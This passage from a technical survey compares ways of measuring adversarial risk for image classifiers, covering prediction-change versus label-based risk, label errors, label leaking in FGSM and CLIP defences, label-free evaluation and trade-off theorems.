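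If errors are as stable as correct predictions, prediction-change risk is one minus the ratio of robust to clean accuracy. This gives rough estimates of 21.3% for the CIFAR-10 model and 24.1% for the ImageNet model. Networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so their errors are probably less stable than their correct predictions, which would make the true values higher.

RobustBench doesn't report how many errors are stable, and its standard evaluation doesn't measure this because it attacks only the images a model classifies correctly. In Croce and Andriushchenko's demonstration on 50 CIFAR-10 images, the model classified 46 correctly, and two attacks run in turn made it misclassify 20 of those, leaving a robust accuracy of 52%. The attacks skipped the four images it had already misclassified. Prediction-change risk on this sample is therefore at least 20 in 50, or 40%, and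 would be 48% if the other four predictions could change too. Attacking those four images, with any changed prediction counted as a success, would help show whether they can. Each success would raise the lower limit by 2 percentage points.

The intervals also depend on the attack used to measure robust accuracy. The second-ranked CIFAR-10 model, MeanSparse, has a clean accuracy of 93.60%. Its robust accuracy is 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under a stronger attack adapted to the model. The AutoAttack result gives an interval from 18.32% to 24.72%, and the stronger attack gives one from 20.50% to 26.90%. For the images tested, the lower limit is valid even if the attack was weak, but the upper limit holds only if the attack missed no adversarial examples. The choice of attack also affects the ranking. Bunzel uses AutoAttack alone and ranks MeanSparse first, while RobustBench uses the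 lowest robust accuracy known for each model.

### When the gap matters

For an accurate classifier, the gap is small at every radius. Szegedy and colleagues' two MNIST networks with hidden layers had test errors of about 1.6%, so each network's two risks can differ by at most about 1.6 percentage points on the test set. The linear model that needed the largest distortion had a test error of 20%, so its risks could differ by up to 20 points.

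The typical gap also depends on the dataset. Bunzel's averages cover the robust models on RobustBench. The average gap can be no larger than the average standard risk, which is 12.5% for the 98 CIFAR-10 models tested with the ℓ∞ norm, 26.9% for the 30 ImageNet models and 33.4% for the 38 CIFAR-100 models. On the harder datasets, prediction-change risk could therefore leave out a large part of the label-based risk.

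Training for robustness also tends to increase standard risk. Bunzel compared each robust ImageNet model with an ordinary model of the same architecture and found that the robust models were 8.5 points less accurate on average. Defended and undefended networks therefore usually differ in accuracy, so comparing them by prediction-change risk can exaggerate how much the defence helped.

Two ResNet-50 networks on the ImageNet list show how much prediction-change risk could exaggerate the benefit of a defence. The undefended network has a clean accuracy of 76.52% and a robust accuracy of 0%. The defended one has 64.02% and 34.96%, so the defence lowers label-based risk by 34.96 points, from 100% to 65.04%. If the undefended network has no stable errors, which seems likely for a network so easy to attack, its prediction-change risk is also 100%. The defended network's prediction-change risk is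 between 29.06% and 65.04%, so the defence lowers this risk by between 35 and 71 points. Any reduction beyond 35 points would come from the defended network's stable errors.

The gap matters much less for judging only whether a network resists attack at all. The undefended ResNet-50 has a prediction-change risk of at least 76.52%, so it doesn't resist attack by either measure.

### How two models can swap rank

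Suppose two models classify the same 1,000 images, and an exact search finds every prediction that a perturbation can change.

| Images | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right, prediction can't change | 700 | 600 |
| Right, prediction can change | 250 | 100 |
| Wrong, prediction can change | 40 | 100 |
| Wrong, prediction can't change | 10 | 200 |
| **Standard risk** | 5% | 30% |
| **Label-based risk** | 30% | 40% |
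| **Prediction-change risk** | 29% | 20% |

Model A is more accurate both with and without an attack, but Model B has the lower prediction-change risk because it has 190 more stable errors. Risk also rises less under attack for Model B (10 points) than for Model A (25 points), because Model B has fewer correct predictions that an attack can turn into errors.

Two models can swap order only if their stable-error rates differ by more than their label-based risks do. A model's stable-error rate can't exceed its standard risk, so a swap is impossible if the difference in label-based risk is at least the standard risk of the model with the higher label-based risk. On CIFAR-10, the leading robust model must therefore also have a lower prediction-change risk than the undefended network on the list, which has a label-based risk of 100% and a standard risk of 5.22%. The rule doesn't settle the order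 of the top two models. Their label-based risks differ by 0.61 points, or 61 of the 10,000 test images, so MeanSparse would have the lower prediction-change risk if it had at least 62 more stable errors than the leader.

Two models near the bottom of the CIFAR-10 list would probably switch order if they were ranked by prediction-change risk instead of label-based risk. The model in 89th place has a clean accuracy of 90.25% and a robust accuracy of 36.45%. The model in 92nd place, a small five-layer network, has a clean accuracy of 44.73% and a robust accuracy of 32.64%. The small network's label-based risk is 3.81 percentage points higher, but its prediction-change risk could be anywhere from 12.09% to 67.36%, while the other model's is between 53.80% and 63.55%.

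Assuming these figures are exact, the small network certainly has the lower prediction-change risk if more than about a quarter of its errors are stable. That seems plausible, because 73% of its correct predictions stay the same under the attack and it was trained to make its predictions provably stable. If each model's errors were as stable as its correct predictions, prediction-change risk would be 27% for the small network and 60% for the other model. Someone using prediction-change risk alone would then strongly prefer the small network, even though it misclassifies more than half of the unperturbed images.

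Proving that such a swap has happened requires information about the models' errors, not just their clean and robust accuracy. Those accuracies are always compatible with both models having no stable errors, in which case the two risks rank the models identically.

### Mistaken labels in the test set

Some apparent stable errors are correct predictions on mislabelled images. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for label errors in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and crowd workers checked them, confirming an average of 51% of the flagged examples as errors. The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3% across the ten test sets and was at least 6% for ImageNet's validation set.

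Prediction-change risk doesn't use labels, so mistaken labels can't affect it. They can affect measured label-based risk only for images whose predictions stay the same under every allowed perturbation. If a perturbation can change an image's prediction, the image counts towards label-based risk whatever its label is.

Suppose a photograph of a wolf is mislabelled "husky" and no perturbation in the ball changes the classifier's prediction. A prediction of "wolf" is then scored as a stable error although it is correct, and a prediction of "husky" is scored as a robust success although it is wrong. A prediction of "fox" is scored as an error with either label. Mislabelled images can therefore make measured label-based risk too high or too low, by at most their share of the test set.

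The leading ImageNet model has a reported robust accuracy of 59.68%, but if 6% of the images used to test it are mislabelled, its robust accuracy against the true labels could be anywhere from 53.7% to 65.7%. The extremes are unlikely, since they require every mislabelled image to have a stable prediction and all the label errors to shift the result in the same direction. But the top two ImageNet models on RobustBench are only 0.12 points apart, so label errors could easily determine which ranks first.

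Label errors can also affect comparisons of ordinary accuracy. Northcutt and colleagues found that, with corrected ImageNet labels, ResNet-18 would outperform the larger ResNet-50 if the prevalence of originally mislabelled images rose by 6%.

The interval for prediction-change risk remains valid despite these mistakes, because the identity holds for any labels as long as clean and robust accuracy use the same ones. If the attack found every vulnerable image, the leading ImageNet model's prediction-change risk is still between 18.94% and 40.32%.

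A classifier that gave every ImageNet image its true label throughout the ball would have a prediction-change risk of zero but a measured label-based risk of about 6%, because some recorded labels are wrong. Prediction-change risk would therefore be the more accurate measure for that classifier. It could be the less accurate measure for the current leader, because it could miss up to 21 points of errors as measured against the recorded labels, while mistaken labels can distort the leader's label-based risk by about 6 points.

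## Attacking and evaluating without labels

Pinot and colleagues adopted prediction-change risk, arguing that an adversary has no access to the ground-truth distribution. This could mean that the adversary doesn't know which images the classifier will receive, what the correct label of the original image is, or whether a perturbation has changed what the image shows. Only the second is a reason to prefer prediction-change risk.

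### Three kinds of missing information

Prediction-change risk is a probability over randomly drawn images, so, like label-based risk, it depends on the distribution of images. An adversary who doesn't know that distribution can't calculate either risk exactly, but can estimate both from a labelled sample. An adversary attacking a single photograph doesn't need to know the distribution.

An evaluator can estimate prediction-change risk from an unlabeled sample, but not label-based or error-region risk, because without labels the evaluator can't tell which of the original predictions were wrong.

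If only the perturbed images lack labels, the evaluator can estimate label-based risk directly, but estimating error-region risk requires assuming that each original image's label applies throughout the ball around it. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) calls this assumption "label propagation".

Diochnos and colleagues also distinguish between access to the true labelling, to the classifier and to the distribution. In their bit-string problem, an attacker who can only query the classifier needs 100 queries to recover its rule. Each query is a string of 1s with a single 0, and the answer 0 means that the rule requires that bit to be 1. If the attacker also knows that the strings are uniformly random, they can compute the exact prediction-change risk at every radius from the rule. They still don't know the true rule or the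 other two risks.

### Attackers who know what their image shows

In most of the scenarios that Gilmer and colleagues describe, the attacker supplies the input and so knows what it is. For example, a pirate trying to stream a pay-per-view boxing match past an automated copyright filter knows that the stream is the boxing match, just as a spammer knows that an email is spam. Gilmer and colleagues also collected pictures that people had posted after fooling Not Hotdog, a smartphone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. The pictures included a granola bar and a traffic cone. The people who took them presumably knew nothing about the app's model, but they knew they weren't photographing hot dogs.

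Such attackers want only some changes in the prediction. Suppose the copyright filter already misses the pirate's stream. A perturbation that makes the filter detect the stream would expose the pirate, but prediction-change risk counts it as a successful attack. If no perturbation in the ball would make the filter detect the stream, the pirate is safe, yet the stream adds nothing to prediction-change risk.

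Gilmer and colleagues call submitting an unmodified input and hoping that the classifier gets it wrong a "test set attack". Its success rate equals the standard risk. Label-based risk includes all of these successes, while prediction-change risk leaves out the stable errors. Gilmer and colleagues therefore advise assuming that a defence which increases test error makes a system less secure. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagrees in a separate passage, arguing that security also depends on whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models, so the error rate on an ordinary test set isn't decisive.

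Some attackers don't know the labels, for example when they want to alter millions of scraped photographs automatically. They can still attack by using the classifier's own prediction as the label.

### One gradient step with the predicted label

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) perturbs an image in a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y)).

Here J(x, y) is the network's loss for label y, and its gradient ∇J shows how the loss changes with each pixel. The method moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss, using only the sign of the gradient. Normally y is the true label. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) also tests a version that uses the network's prediction as y.

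Suppose an image has two pixels, and a classifier computes the score 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 0.6. It predicts "dog" if the score is positive and "cat" if it is negative. The image (0.5, 0.5) has a score of 0.1, so the classifier predicts "dog". To increase the loss for "dog", the attack has to lower the score. With ε = 0.03, it moves the image to (0.47, 0.53), where the score is −0.11 and the prediction is "cat".

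If the photograph shows a dog, the predicted label is the true label, so the two versions of the attack are identical and this one succeeds by either measure. If the photograph shows a cat, the attack has corrected a mistake, but it still counts as a success under prediction-change risk. The true-label version would move the image the other way, to (0.53, 0.47), where the score is 0.31 and the prediction is still "dog". An evaluator who used only that version could therefore wrongly conclude that the error is stable.

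After a predicted-label attack, an evaluator who checks only the perturbed copies against the labels would count the cat photograph as correctly classified. Label-based risk counts it as a failure because the classifier got the original wrong.

In *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2020) measured how many mistakes a small perturbation can correct. They were concerned about a "false friend" who secretly alters test images so that a bad model passes inspection. A mistake that a perturbation can correct is not a stable error, so their results also put an upper limit on the number of stable errors. The table applies this reasoning to three networks that they trained on attacked images, with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

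| Dataset | Accuracy on unperturbed images | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy with helpful perturbations | Share of errors corrected | Stable errors, as a share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.08% | 51.98% | 96.92% | 81% | at most 3.08% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.19% | 28.21% | 84.87% | 63% | at most 15.13% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 47.23% | 22.03% | 71.95% | 47% | at most 28.05% |

For the CIFAR-10 network, standard risk alone limits the gap between the two risks to 15.92 points. The corrected mistakes lower this limit to 3.08 points. They also show that this network's errors are less stable than its correct predictions, since at most 19% of the errors are stable, while 62% of the correct predictions stayed correct under the attack. On Tiny-ImageNet, the gap could still be large. Ordinary networks, trained without attacked images, had 0% accuracy under attack and 100% with helpful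 perturbations on all three datasets, so both of their risks are 100%.

The helpful perturbations were aimed at the correct label, so these results don't show how often a predicted-label attack would correct a mistake by accident. It probably happens often, because Tao and colleagues succeeded much less often when they tried to push misclassified images toward other fixed labels, which suggests that the correct label is usually one of the closest alternatives.

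### Label leaking

Attacks that use the true label can mislead evaluators in a different way. Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 classifiers on ImageNet, replacing 16 of the 32 images in each batch with attacked copies. They chose ε at random up to 16 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. They trained and tested one network with true-label FGSM, and another with a single step towards the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability, which doesn't require the true label. The table gives accuracy on the 50,000 validation images.

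| Attack used in training and testing | Unperturbed | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with the true label | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Step towards the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

At ε = 8, the first network was 12.1 points more accurate on attacked images than on the originals. It had been wrong on 23.4% of the originals, so the attack must have corrected more than half of its mistakes. These figures can't be estimates of robust accuracy, which can never exceed ordinary accuracy because the ε-ball includes the original image.

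Kurakin and colleagues named the effect label leaking. FGSM moves each pixel up or down by the same amount, in a pattern that depends on the label in the formula. A network trained on many of these patterns with the correct labels can learn to recognize the label from the pattern. If the formula uses the predicted label instead, the pattern adds no information about the correct label beyond what the network has already computed.

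"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" defines a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial image made with the true label but misclassifies the corresponding image made without it. The paper also reports 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images for an older MNIST classifier. Nobody had noticed this leak because the attack caused many more errors than the leak prevented.

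Kurakin and colleagues recommend using the predicted label instead of the true one when testing with one-step attacks, but the same replacement worked badly in training. They tested several networks with true-label FGSM at ε = 8 after 90,000 training steps. Accuracy was 37.9% without adversarial training, 40.9% after adversarial training with predicted labels and 76.2% after adversarial training with the least likely class. The network trained with true labels scored 85.3%, but label leaking inflated that result.

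*Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) kept the true label and reported that true-label FGSM did more damage than steps towards the least likely class or a random class, even against networks trained to resist it. That is a reasonable argument for using the stronger attack, but an evaluator who uses it still needs to check for label leaking. Avoiding label leaking doesn't guarantee robustness. A network trained on single least-likely-class steps fell to 1.5% accuracy when Kurakin and colleagues repeated the step many times at ε = 16.

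### Leaking in vision-language classifiers

Kurakin and colleagues found no label leaking with attacks that take many steps, but it has since appeared with such attacks in tests of defences for the image-text model CLIP. CLIP converts an image and a set of captions, such as "A photo of a dog", into lists of numbers called embeddings. It then chooses the caption whose embedding is most similar to the image's.

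*ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) defends CLIP without changing its training. It makes five flipped or rotated copies of each image and compares their embeddings with the original's. If the differences all point in a similar direction, which suggests an attack, the defence shifts the image's embedding in their average direction. Across 13 datasets, accuracy averaged 60.2% on unperturbed images and 80.9% under a ten-step attack that used the true label.

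Su and Balogh suspected that the attack pushed embeddings away from the true label so consistently that the defence could reverse the push. They tested this on six datasets by changing how much the attack relied on the true label.

| Attack | Undefended CLIP | CLIP with ATAC |
|---|---|---|
| True label, radius 4/255 | 0.03% | 81.36% |
| True label, radius 127.5/255 | 0.00% | 88.74% |
| True label, stopping at the first error | 0.03% | 54.13% |
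| No label, moving the embedding away from the original | 10.04% | 37.51% |
| Towards one particular wrong label | 0.21% | 35.44% |

The defence scored higher when the attacker could make much larger changes. Gilmer and colleagues call this "hardness inversion" and treat it as a sign of an incomplete evaluation. The last row is another example. An attacker who may cause any error can also aim for a particular one, so accuracy shouldn't be higher against the less restricted attacker.

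Su and Balogh report that accuracy under attack no longer exceeds ordinary accuracy once the attack relies less on the true label. This holds for the attacks in the last two rows of the table. But when the true-label attack stopped at the first error, accuracy on the texture dataset DTD was still higher under attack (49.7%) than on unperturbed images (38.5%). An attack designed around the defence did far more damage than any of these, reducing average accuracy from 76.7% to 7.2% on six datasets, two of them also used in the earlier tests.

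*ReACT-CLIP* (2026) describes the same artifact and avoids it by attacking only the images that undefended CLIP classifies correctly. It leaves the others unperturbed and reports new results for earlier defences under this rule. The rule prevents an attack from correcting CLIP's mistakes, but a defence can still exploit the direction of the attack on the images it does attack, where the attack still uses the true label. Using the predicted label instead wouldn't help, because the two labels are the same for these images. The rule also gives a defence full credit for any image that it gets right and undefended CLIP gets wrong, since that image isn't attacked.

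### Evaluation on unlabelled and generated images

An evaluator without labels can record the prediction on each image, run an attack against that prediction and count the changes. This gives a lower bound on prediction-change risk for the sample. Some tests of vision-language models use a similar count but apply fixed alterations instead of searching for the worst one. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) scores robustness in answering questions about images as the share of answers that stay consistent after a perturbation, so a wrong answer that is repeated counts as robust.

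Attacking every image is slow, so researchers have looked for faster measures. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) uses the margin, the gap between a network's highest and second-highest class scores. The method attacks 500 images to find the margin threshold that best separates robust predictions from fragile ones. It then estimates robust accuracy on more than 10,000 images as the share classified correctly with a margin above that threshold. The method needs labels only to check correctness. Without that check, the same calculation would estimate the share of stable predictions, or one minus prediction-change risk.

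*RDI* (2025) scores a model without attacking it, by comparing distances between images within a class and across classes, measured in the network's internal features. This takes about a thirtieth of the time of an evaluation with a standard iterative attack. The score correlates with attack success rates, so it may help rank models, but it doesn't estimate either risk.

Evaluators can also use generated images when real ones are scarce or private. Li (2023), in *GREAT Score*, averaged a guaranteed safe perturbation size over images from a generative model and used the method to audit online face recognition services. The result describes the generator's images, which may differ from those a service receives. If an evaluator asks a generator for a cat and uses "cat" as the label, the label is wrong whenever the generator produces something else. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language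 Models* (2026) used recent image generators to produce sequences of gradually changing pictures and found that the changes were still difficult to control fully.

### What a small labelled sample adds

Suppose an attack changes the predictions on 22% of 10,000 unlabelled images, and the classifier is wrong on 6% of a separate labelled sample of 500. If both samples come from the same distribution and the attack finds every image whose prediction can be changed, the bounds derived earlier put label-based risk between 22% and 28%. Sampling error widens this range to roughly 21% to 30%.

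Attacking the labelled images as well gives a single estimate of label-based risk instead of an interval. The classifier gets 30 of the 500 images wrong. If 10 of those errors are stable, the stable-error rate is about 2%, and the estimate is 22% + 2% = 24%.

This is a case of prediction-powered inference, a general method for combining many cheap measurements with a few expensive ones. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the formula:

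estimate = λ × (average of g on the unlabelled sample) + (average of Z − λg on the labelled sample).

Z is 1 if an image counts towards label-based risk, which requires a label to measure. The variable g is 1 if the image's prediction can change, which can be measured without a label, and λ sets how much weight g gets. With λ = 1, Z − g is 1 for stable errors and 0 for every other image, so the formula adds the stable-error rate to prediction-change risk. The estimate is correct on average even if g is a poor substitute for Z.

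In the example, the combined estimate has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. The 500 labelled images alone would give a margin of about 3.7 points, and matching the combined estimate would take around 3,200 labelled images. A weak attack would still make the result too low, but only by missing correctly classified images whose predictions can change. Missing a change on a misclassified image does not affect the result on average, because the image moves from one part of the sum to the other.

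Without true labels, an evaluator might treat the classifier's predictions as correct, which makes the two risks equal by assumption. *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) warns about the same shortcut in a different problem, guaranteeing that a system's error rate stays below a chosen limit. Treating inaccurate substitute labels as real can invalidate that guarantee, and a few true labels can correct for the inaccuracy.

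All of these calculations require the labelled and unlabelled images to come from the same distribution. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025), which estimates ordinary accuracy from a few labels and the scores of several classifiers, makes the same assumption. This assumption could easily fail if the labelled images come from a clean benchmark and the unlabelled ones from a camera in fog. If the classifier's standard risk in fog is 20% instead of 6%, and its prediction-change risk is 22%, its label-based risk could be as high as 42%. An evaluator could avoid this error by labelling a few hundred of the foggy images.

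## When the true label changes inside the ball

Label-based risk counts the stable errors that prediction-change risk leaves out, but neither measure accounts for what the perturbed image shows. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a handwritten "4", and a perturbation in the ball closes the top of the digit, turning it into a 9. If the classifier now predicts "9", it is correct, but both measures count a successful attack. If it still predicts "4", neither measure counts the error.

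*On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (Chowdhury and Urner, 2021) gives an extreme example with only two possible inputs. The two inputs are equally common, have different true labels and lie less than one radius apart. The table compares a classifier that gives every point its true label with one that always gives the same label.

| Classifier | Standard risk | Prediction-change risk | Label-based risk | Error-region risk |
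|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Constant | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The constant classifier has the lower prediction-change risk and the lower label-based risk, although it is wrong half the time and an attacker can always reach a point where it is wrong. No classifier can have a label-based risk below 0.5 here, so a training method that fully minimized this risk would produce a classifier that is wrong on half of all inputs.

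### Bounds on error-region risk

The three risks are equal if the classifier is right on every original image and no perturbation in the ball changes the true label (truth proximity). If a condition fails on a few images, the risks can differ by at most the share of images where it fails.

To derive the bounds, let ν again be the truth-change rate, the probability that the true label changes somewhere in the ball. Suppose an image x counts towards error-region risk, so some x′ in the ball has h(x′) ≠ c(x′). If h classifies x correctly and the true label is the same throughout the ball, then h(x′) ≠ c(x′) = c(x) = h(x), so the prediction changes in the ball. Every image that counts towards error-region risk therefore either counts towards prediction-change risk, is misclassified, or has a true label that changes in the ball.

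For the lower bound, suppose the prediction changes somewhere in the ball but the true label doesn't. The classifier then gives at least two answers where only one is right, so it is wrong somewhere in the ball. Together, the two arguments give

prediction-change risk − ν ≤ error-region risk ≤ prediction-change risk + standard risk + ν.

Label-based risk differs from error-region risk by at most ν in either direction. This range is narrower because label-based risk already includes the stable errors.

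Suppose a classifier has a standard risk of 2% and a prediction-change risk of 10%. If the truth-change rate ν is 1%, its error-region risk is between 9% and 13%. If ν is 30%, the upper limit rises to 42% and the lower limit used above becomes negative, but another lower limit applies. If the true label changes within a ball and the prediction doesn't, the classifier must be wrong somewhere in that ball, so error-region risk is at least ν minus prediction-change risk, or 20% here. When ν is high, a very stable classifier must therefore make many errors under attack.

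### The truth has a prediction-change risk too

The formula for the truth-change rate is

ν = Pr[some x′ in B(x, r) has c(x′) ≠ c(x)],

which is the formula for prediction-change risk with the true labelling c in place of the classifier h. A perfect classifier therefore has a prediction-change risk of ν. Driving this risk below ν requires the classifier to ignore some real changes of class. Matching ν doesn't prove that a classifier is good, though. In the earlier example on a line, the classifier with its threshold in the wrong place also had a prediction-change risk of exactly ν.

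Chowdhury and Urner study the same quantity, which they call the "margin rate". They allow the same input to have different labels on different draws, so they replace the true labelling with the Bayes classifier, which gives each input its most probable label. The margin rate falls towards zero as the radius shrinks. They prove that if the rate is at most ε, the classifier with the lowest label-based risk has a standard risk within ε of the minimum. If every input has only one possible label, that classifier also agrees with the Bayes classifier on all but a fraction ε of inputs.

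This guarantee can fail suddenly. In the example with two inputs, the margin rate jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as the radius exceeds the distance between them. Chowdhury and Urner show that a radius only slightly too large can make the two best classifiers disagree on half of all inputs.

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, prove similar bounds for the probabilities that a network assigns to the labels. The usual robust error compares the network's probabilities at x′ with the true probabilities at x, while their alternative, SCORE, uses the true probabilities at x′. If the comparison uses a proper distance, the two errors differ by at most a constant C, the average over images of the largest change in the true probabilities within the ball. Like ν, C depends only on the data.

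They also trained a network on simulated one-dimensional data for which they could calculate C, about 0.12. At first, training reduced both the usual robust error and SCORE. Once the usual robust error fell below C, it kept falling, but SCORE began to rise because the network had become smoother than the true relationship between inputs and labels.

### A learned rule that is too strict

Diochnos and colleagues' bit-string problem shows how a classifier can look robust because it ignores real changes. Let |h| be the number of bits that must all be 1 for the learned rule to give label 1, and |c| the number for the true rule. The average number of flips needed to change the prediction, or prediction-change robustness, is

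|h|/2 + 2^(−|h|).

If a string has zeros among the learned rule's bits, an attacker must flip all of them to change the prediction. A random string has |h|/2 such zeros on average. A string with no zeros there already gets label 1, so one flip changes its prediction. Such strings have probability 2^(−|h|), so the average number of flips is |h|/2 + 2^(−|h|). For a rule with three bits, this is 1.5 + 0.125 = 1.625.

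The true rule doesn't appear in this formula. Label-based robustness also depends mainly on the learned rule and lies between |h|/4 and |h| + 1/2. Error-region robustness depends on the shorter rule and, if the rules differ, lies between min(|h|, |c|)/16 and min(|h|, |c|) + 1. The attacker can make the two rules disagree by setting the shorter rule's bits to 1 while the longer rule still gives 0.

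In the earlier FIND-S experiment, the learned rule almost always kept all 100 bits when the true rule had 20. The average distance to a changed prediction was therefore about 50 flips, while the average distance to an error was about 10.

The gap is even clearer at a fixed number of flips. The table gives the risks for a learned rule that uses all 100 bits and a true rule that uses 20 of them.

| Bits the attacker may flip | Prediction-change and label-based risk | Truth-change rate ν | Error-region risk |
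|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | almost 0 | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| 10 | almost 0 | 58.8% | 58.8% |
| 15 | almost 0 | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| 50 | 54.0% | 100% | 100% |

With 15 flips, an attacker can make the classifier wrong about nearly every string by changing its true label, yet the label-based risk is about one in a million.

The measures agree much more closely when the learned rule is shorter than the true one. This is the case with the other algorithm in the experiment, which keeps at most eight bits. With eight bits in the learned rule and 20 in the true one, an attacker who may flip four bits can change 63.7% of predictions but only 0.6% of true labels. The standard risk is about 0.4%, so the bounds place error-region risk between 63.1% and 64.7%.

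### A conflict between accuracy and robustness

The interpretation of a well-known theorem also depends on whether a perturbation changes the true label. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task on which no classifier can be both highly accurate and highly robust. The label y is −1 or +1 with equal probability. One feature equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak, each a random number with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

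If d is 10,000 and η is 0.03, each weak feature alone is almost useless for predicting the label. Their average predicts it with more than 99% accuracy, because averaging cancels most of the random variation. But an attacker who can change each feature by 2η, or 0.06, can move the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy. The weak features then look as if they came from the other class, and the accuracy of the averaging classifier falls below 1%.

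Tsipras and colleagues prove that, under this attack, a classifier with standard risk δ has robust accuracy of at most 19δ. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

The reason is that most attacked inputs look exactly like unattacked inputs from the other class whose strong feature happens to be misleading. Those misleading inputs make up 5% of ordinary data. A classifier that is wrong on only 1% of ordinary data can be wrong on at most a fifth of them. It has to give these inputs the opposite answer to be right under attack, so it can be right on at most a fifth of the attacked inputs that resemble them. These make up 95% of attacked inputs, and a fifth of 95% is 19%. (The remaining 5% can't raise the limit.)

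The theorem uses label-based risk, which assumes that the original label y stays correct after the attack. The conflict also applies to prediction-change risk. A classifier with 99% accuracy has a label-based risk of at least 81%. At most 1% of its predictions are stable errors, so its prediction-change risk is at least 80%.

Measuring error-region risk requires deciding what the attacked input's true label is. If the true label is the most probable one given all the features, the attack changes it for almost every input. The Bayes classifier's predictions change with the label, so its error-region risk is zero, and accuracy and robustness don't conflict. But if a person defines the true label by looking only at the strong feature, the attack leaves the label unchanged, and the averaging classifier's changed predictions are mistakes. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that people may do worse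 than machines on some benchmarks because they ignore brittle features.

Pydi and Jog derive the general limit for two classes. An optimal transport cost, which measures how far one class's images must move to match the other's, determines the lowest label-based risk any classifier can achieve. This is also a limit on preserving the original labels, and it doesn't apply to error-region risk.

### Judging by a reference classifier

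In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019) attribute the apparent conflict to an inexact definition of adversarial perturbation. They judge a classifier f against a reference classifier g, such as human vision. A perturbation is adversarial only if f and g agree on the original image and the perturbation changes f's label but not g's. A perturbation that makes a person see a different digit therefore can't be adversarial. An existing mistake by f doesn't count either, because standard risk already includes it.

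With this definition, there is no trade-off if the reference is a Bayes classifier. A Bayes classifier has the lowest possible standard risk, and as the reference it has zero adversarial risk because it cannot disagree with itself. Suggala and colleagues prove that any classifier that minimizes a weighted sum of the two risks is also a Bayes classifier. If the reference is less accurate than a Bayes classifier, there is a trade-off again, because agreeing with the reference's mistakes lowers the adversarial part of the sum.

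They also analyse the older definition, which drops the requirement that g keep its label. The older definition gives the same result if some Bayes classifier has a truth-change rate of zero. Otherwise, once the weight on adversarial risk is large enough, the best classifier for the weighted sum is no longer a Bayes classifier and loses standard accuracy.

Suggala and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation. The inputs lie in two squares, far enough apart that perturbations of ℓ∞ size up to 1 can't cross the midline between them. Labels are random, and in each square the more likely label occurs 70% of the time. They trained linear classifiers on 100,000 examples using the older definition of adversarial risk. Standard risk stayed at its minimum of 30% for radii up to 1. At larger radii it could rise, but only if adversarial risk had a large weight.

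The new definition no longer penalizes a classifier for following a real change of class, but it still doesn't count an error when a classifier ignores one. In the line example, with the true labelling as the reference, the classifier with its threshold at 0.6 has an adversarial risk of 0.05 and a standard risk of 0.10. These add up to 0.15, but its error-region risk is 0.20. The remaining 0.05 comes from dark inputs that an attacker can turn bright while the classifier still outputs "dark".

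Adversarial examples still exist under the new definition. Suggala and colleagues construct a classifier whose standard risk is within 0.02 of the minimum but whose adversarial risk is at least 0.95, counting only perturbations that leave the reference's label unchanged. The classifier gives a tiny weight to each of many irrelevant features. This hardly affects its accuracy on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can change its answer by moving all those features together. High standard accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee robustness, even where the two don't conflict.

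### A different radius for each image

Another response is to keep comparing predictions with the original label but use a smaller ball where classes are close together. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) explains why a single radius works badly. A large radius makes the balls around images from different classes overlap, so no classifier can label both balls correctly, while a small one requires less robustness than it could for images far from any other class.

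Chowdhury and Urner illustrate the problem with four points in the plane. The two points on the left, at heights 0.9 and 1.1, have different labels, as do the two on the right, at heights 0.9 and 2. The left pair limits any radius shared by all four points to 0.1, and a flat boundary at height 1 stays at least that far from every point. But on the right, this boundary passes only 0.1 above the lower point, while a boundary halfway between the points would leave 0.55 on each side.

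Chowdhury and Urner's adaptive loss counts an error if the classifier is wrong on x, or if its prediction changes anywhere in the largest ball around x where the Bayes classifier's label stays the same. The Bayes classifier's adaptive loss is therefore its standard loss. Since nobody knows the Bayes classifier, they estimate the size of the ball from a labelled dataset. They find the distance from x to the nearest example with a different label and multiply it by a constant. If the constant is at most 1/2, balls around examples with different labels never overlap.

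They prove that if every input has only one possible label, the nearest-neighbour classifier's error still approaches zero as the dataset grows when points from these balls are added to the training data. This classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example. They conjecture that the same holds for other learning methods. Chowdhury and Urner (2022) present the argument again in *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy*.

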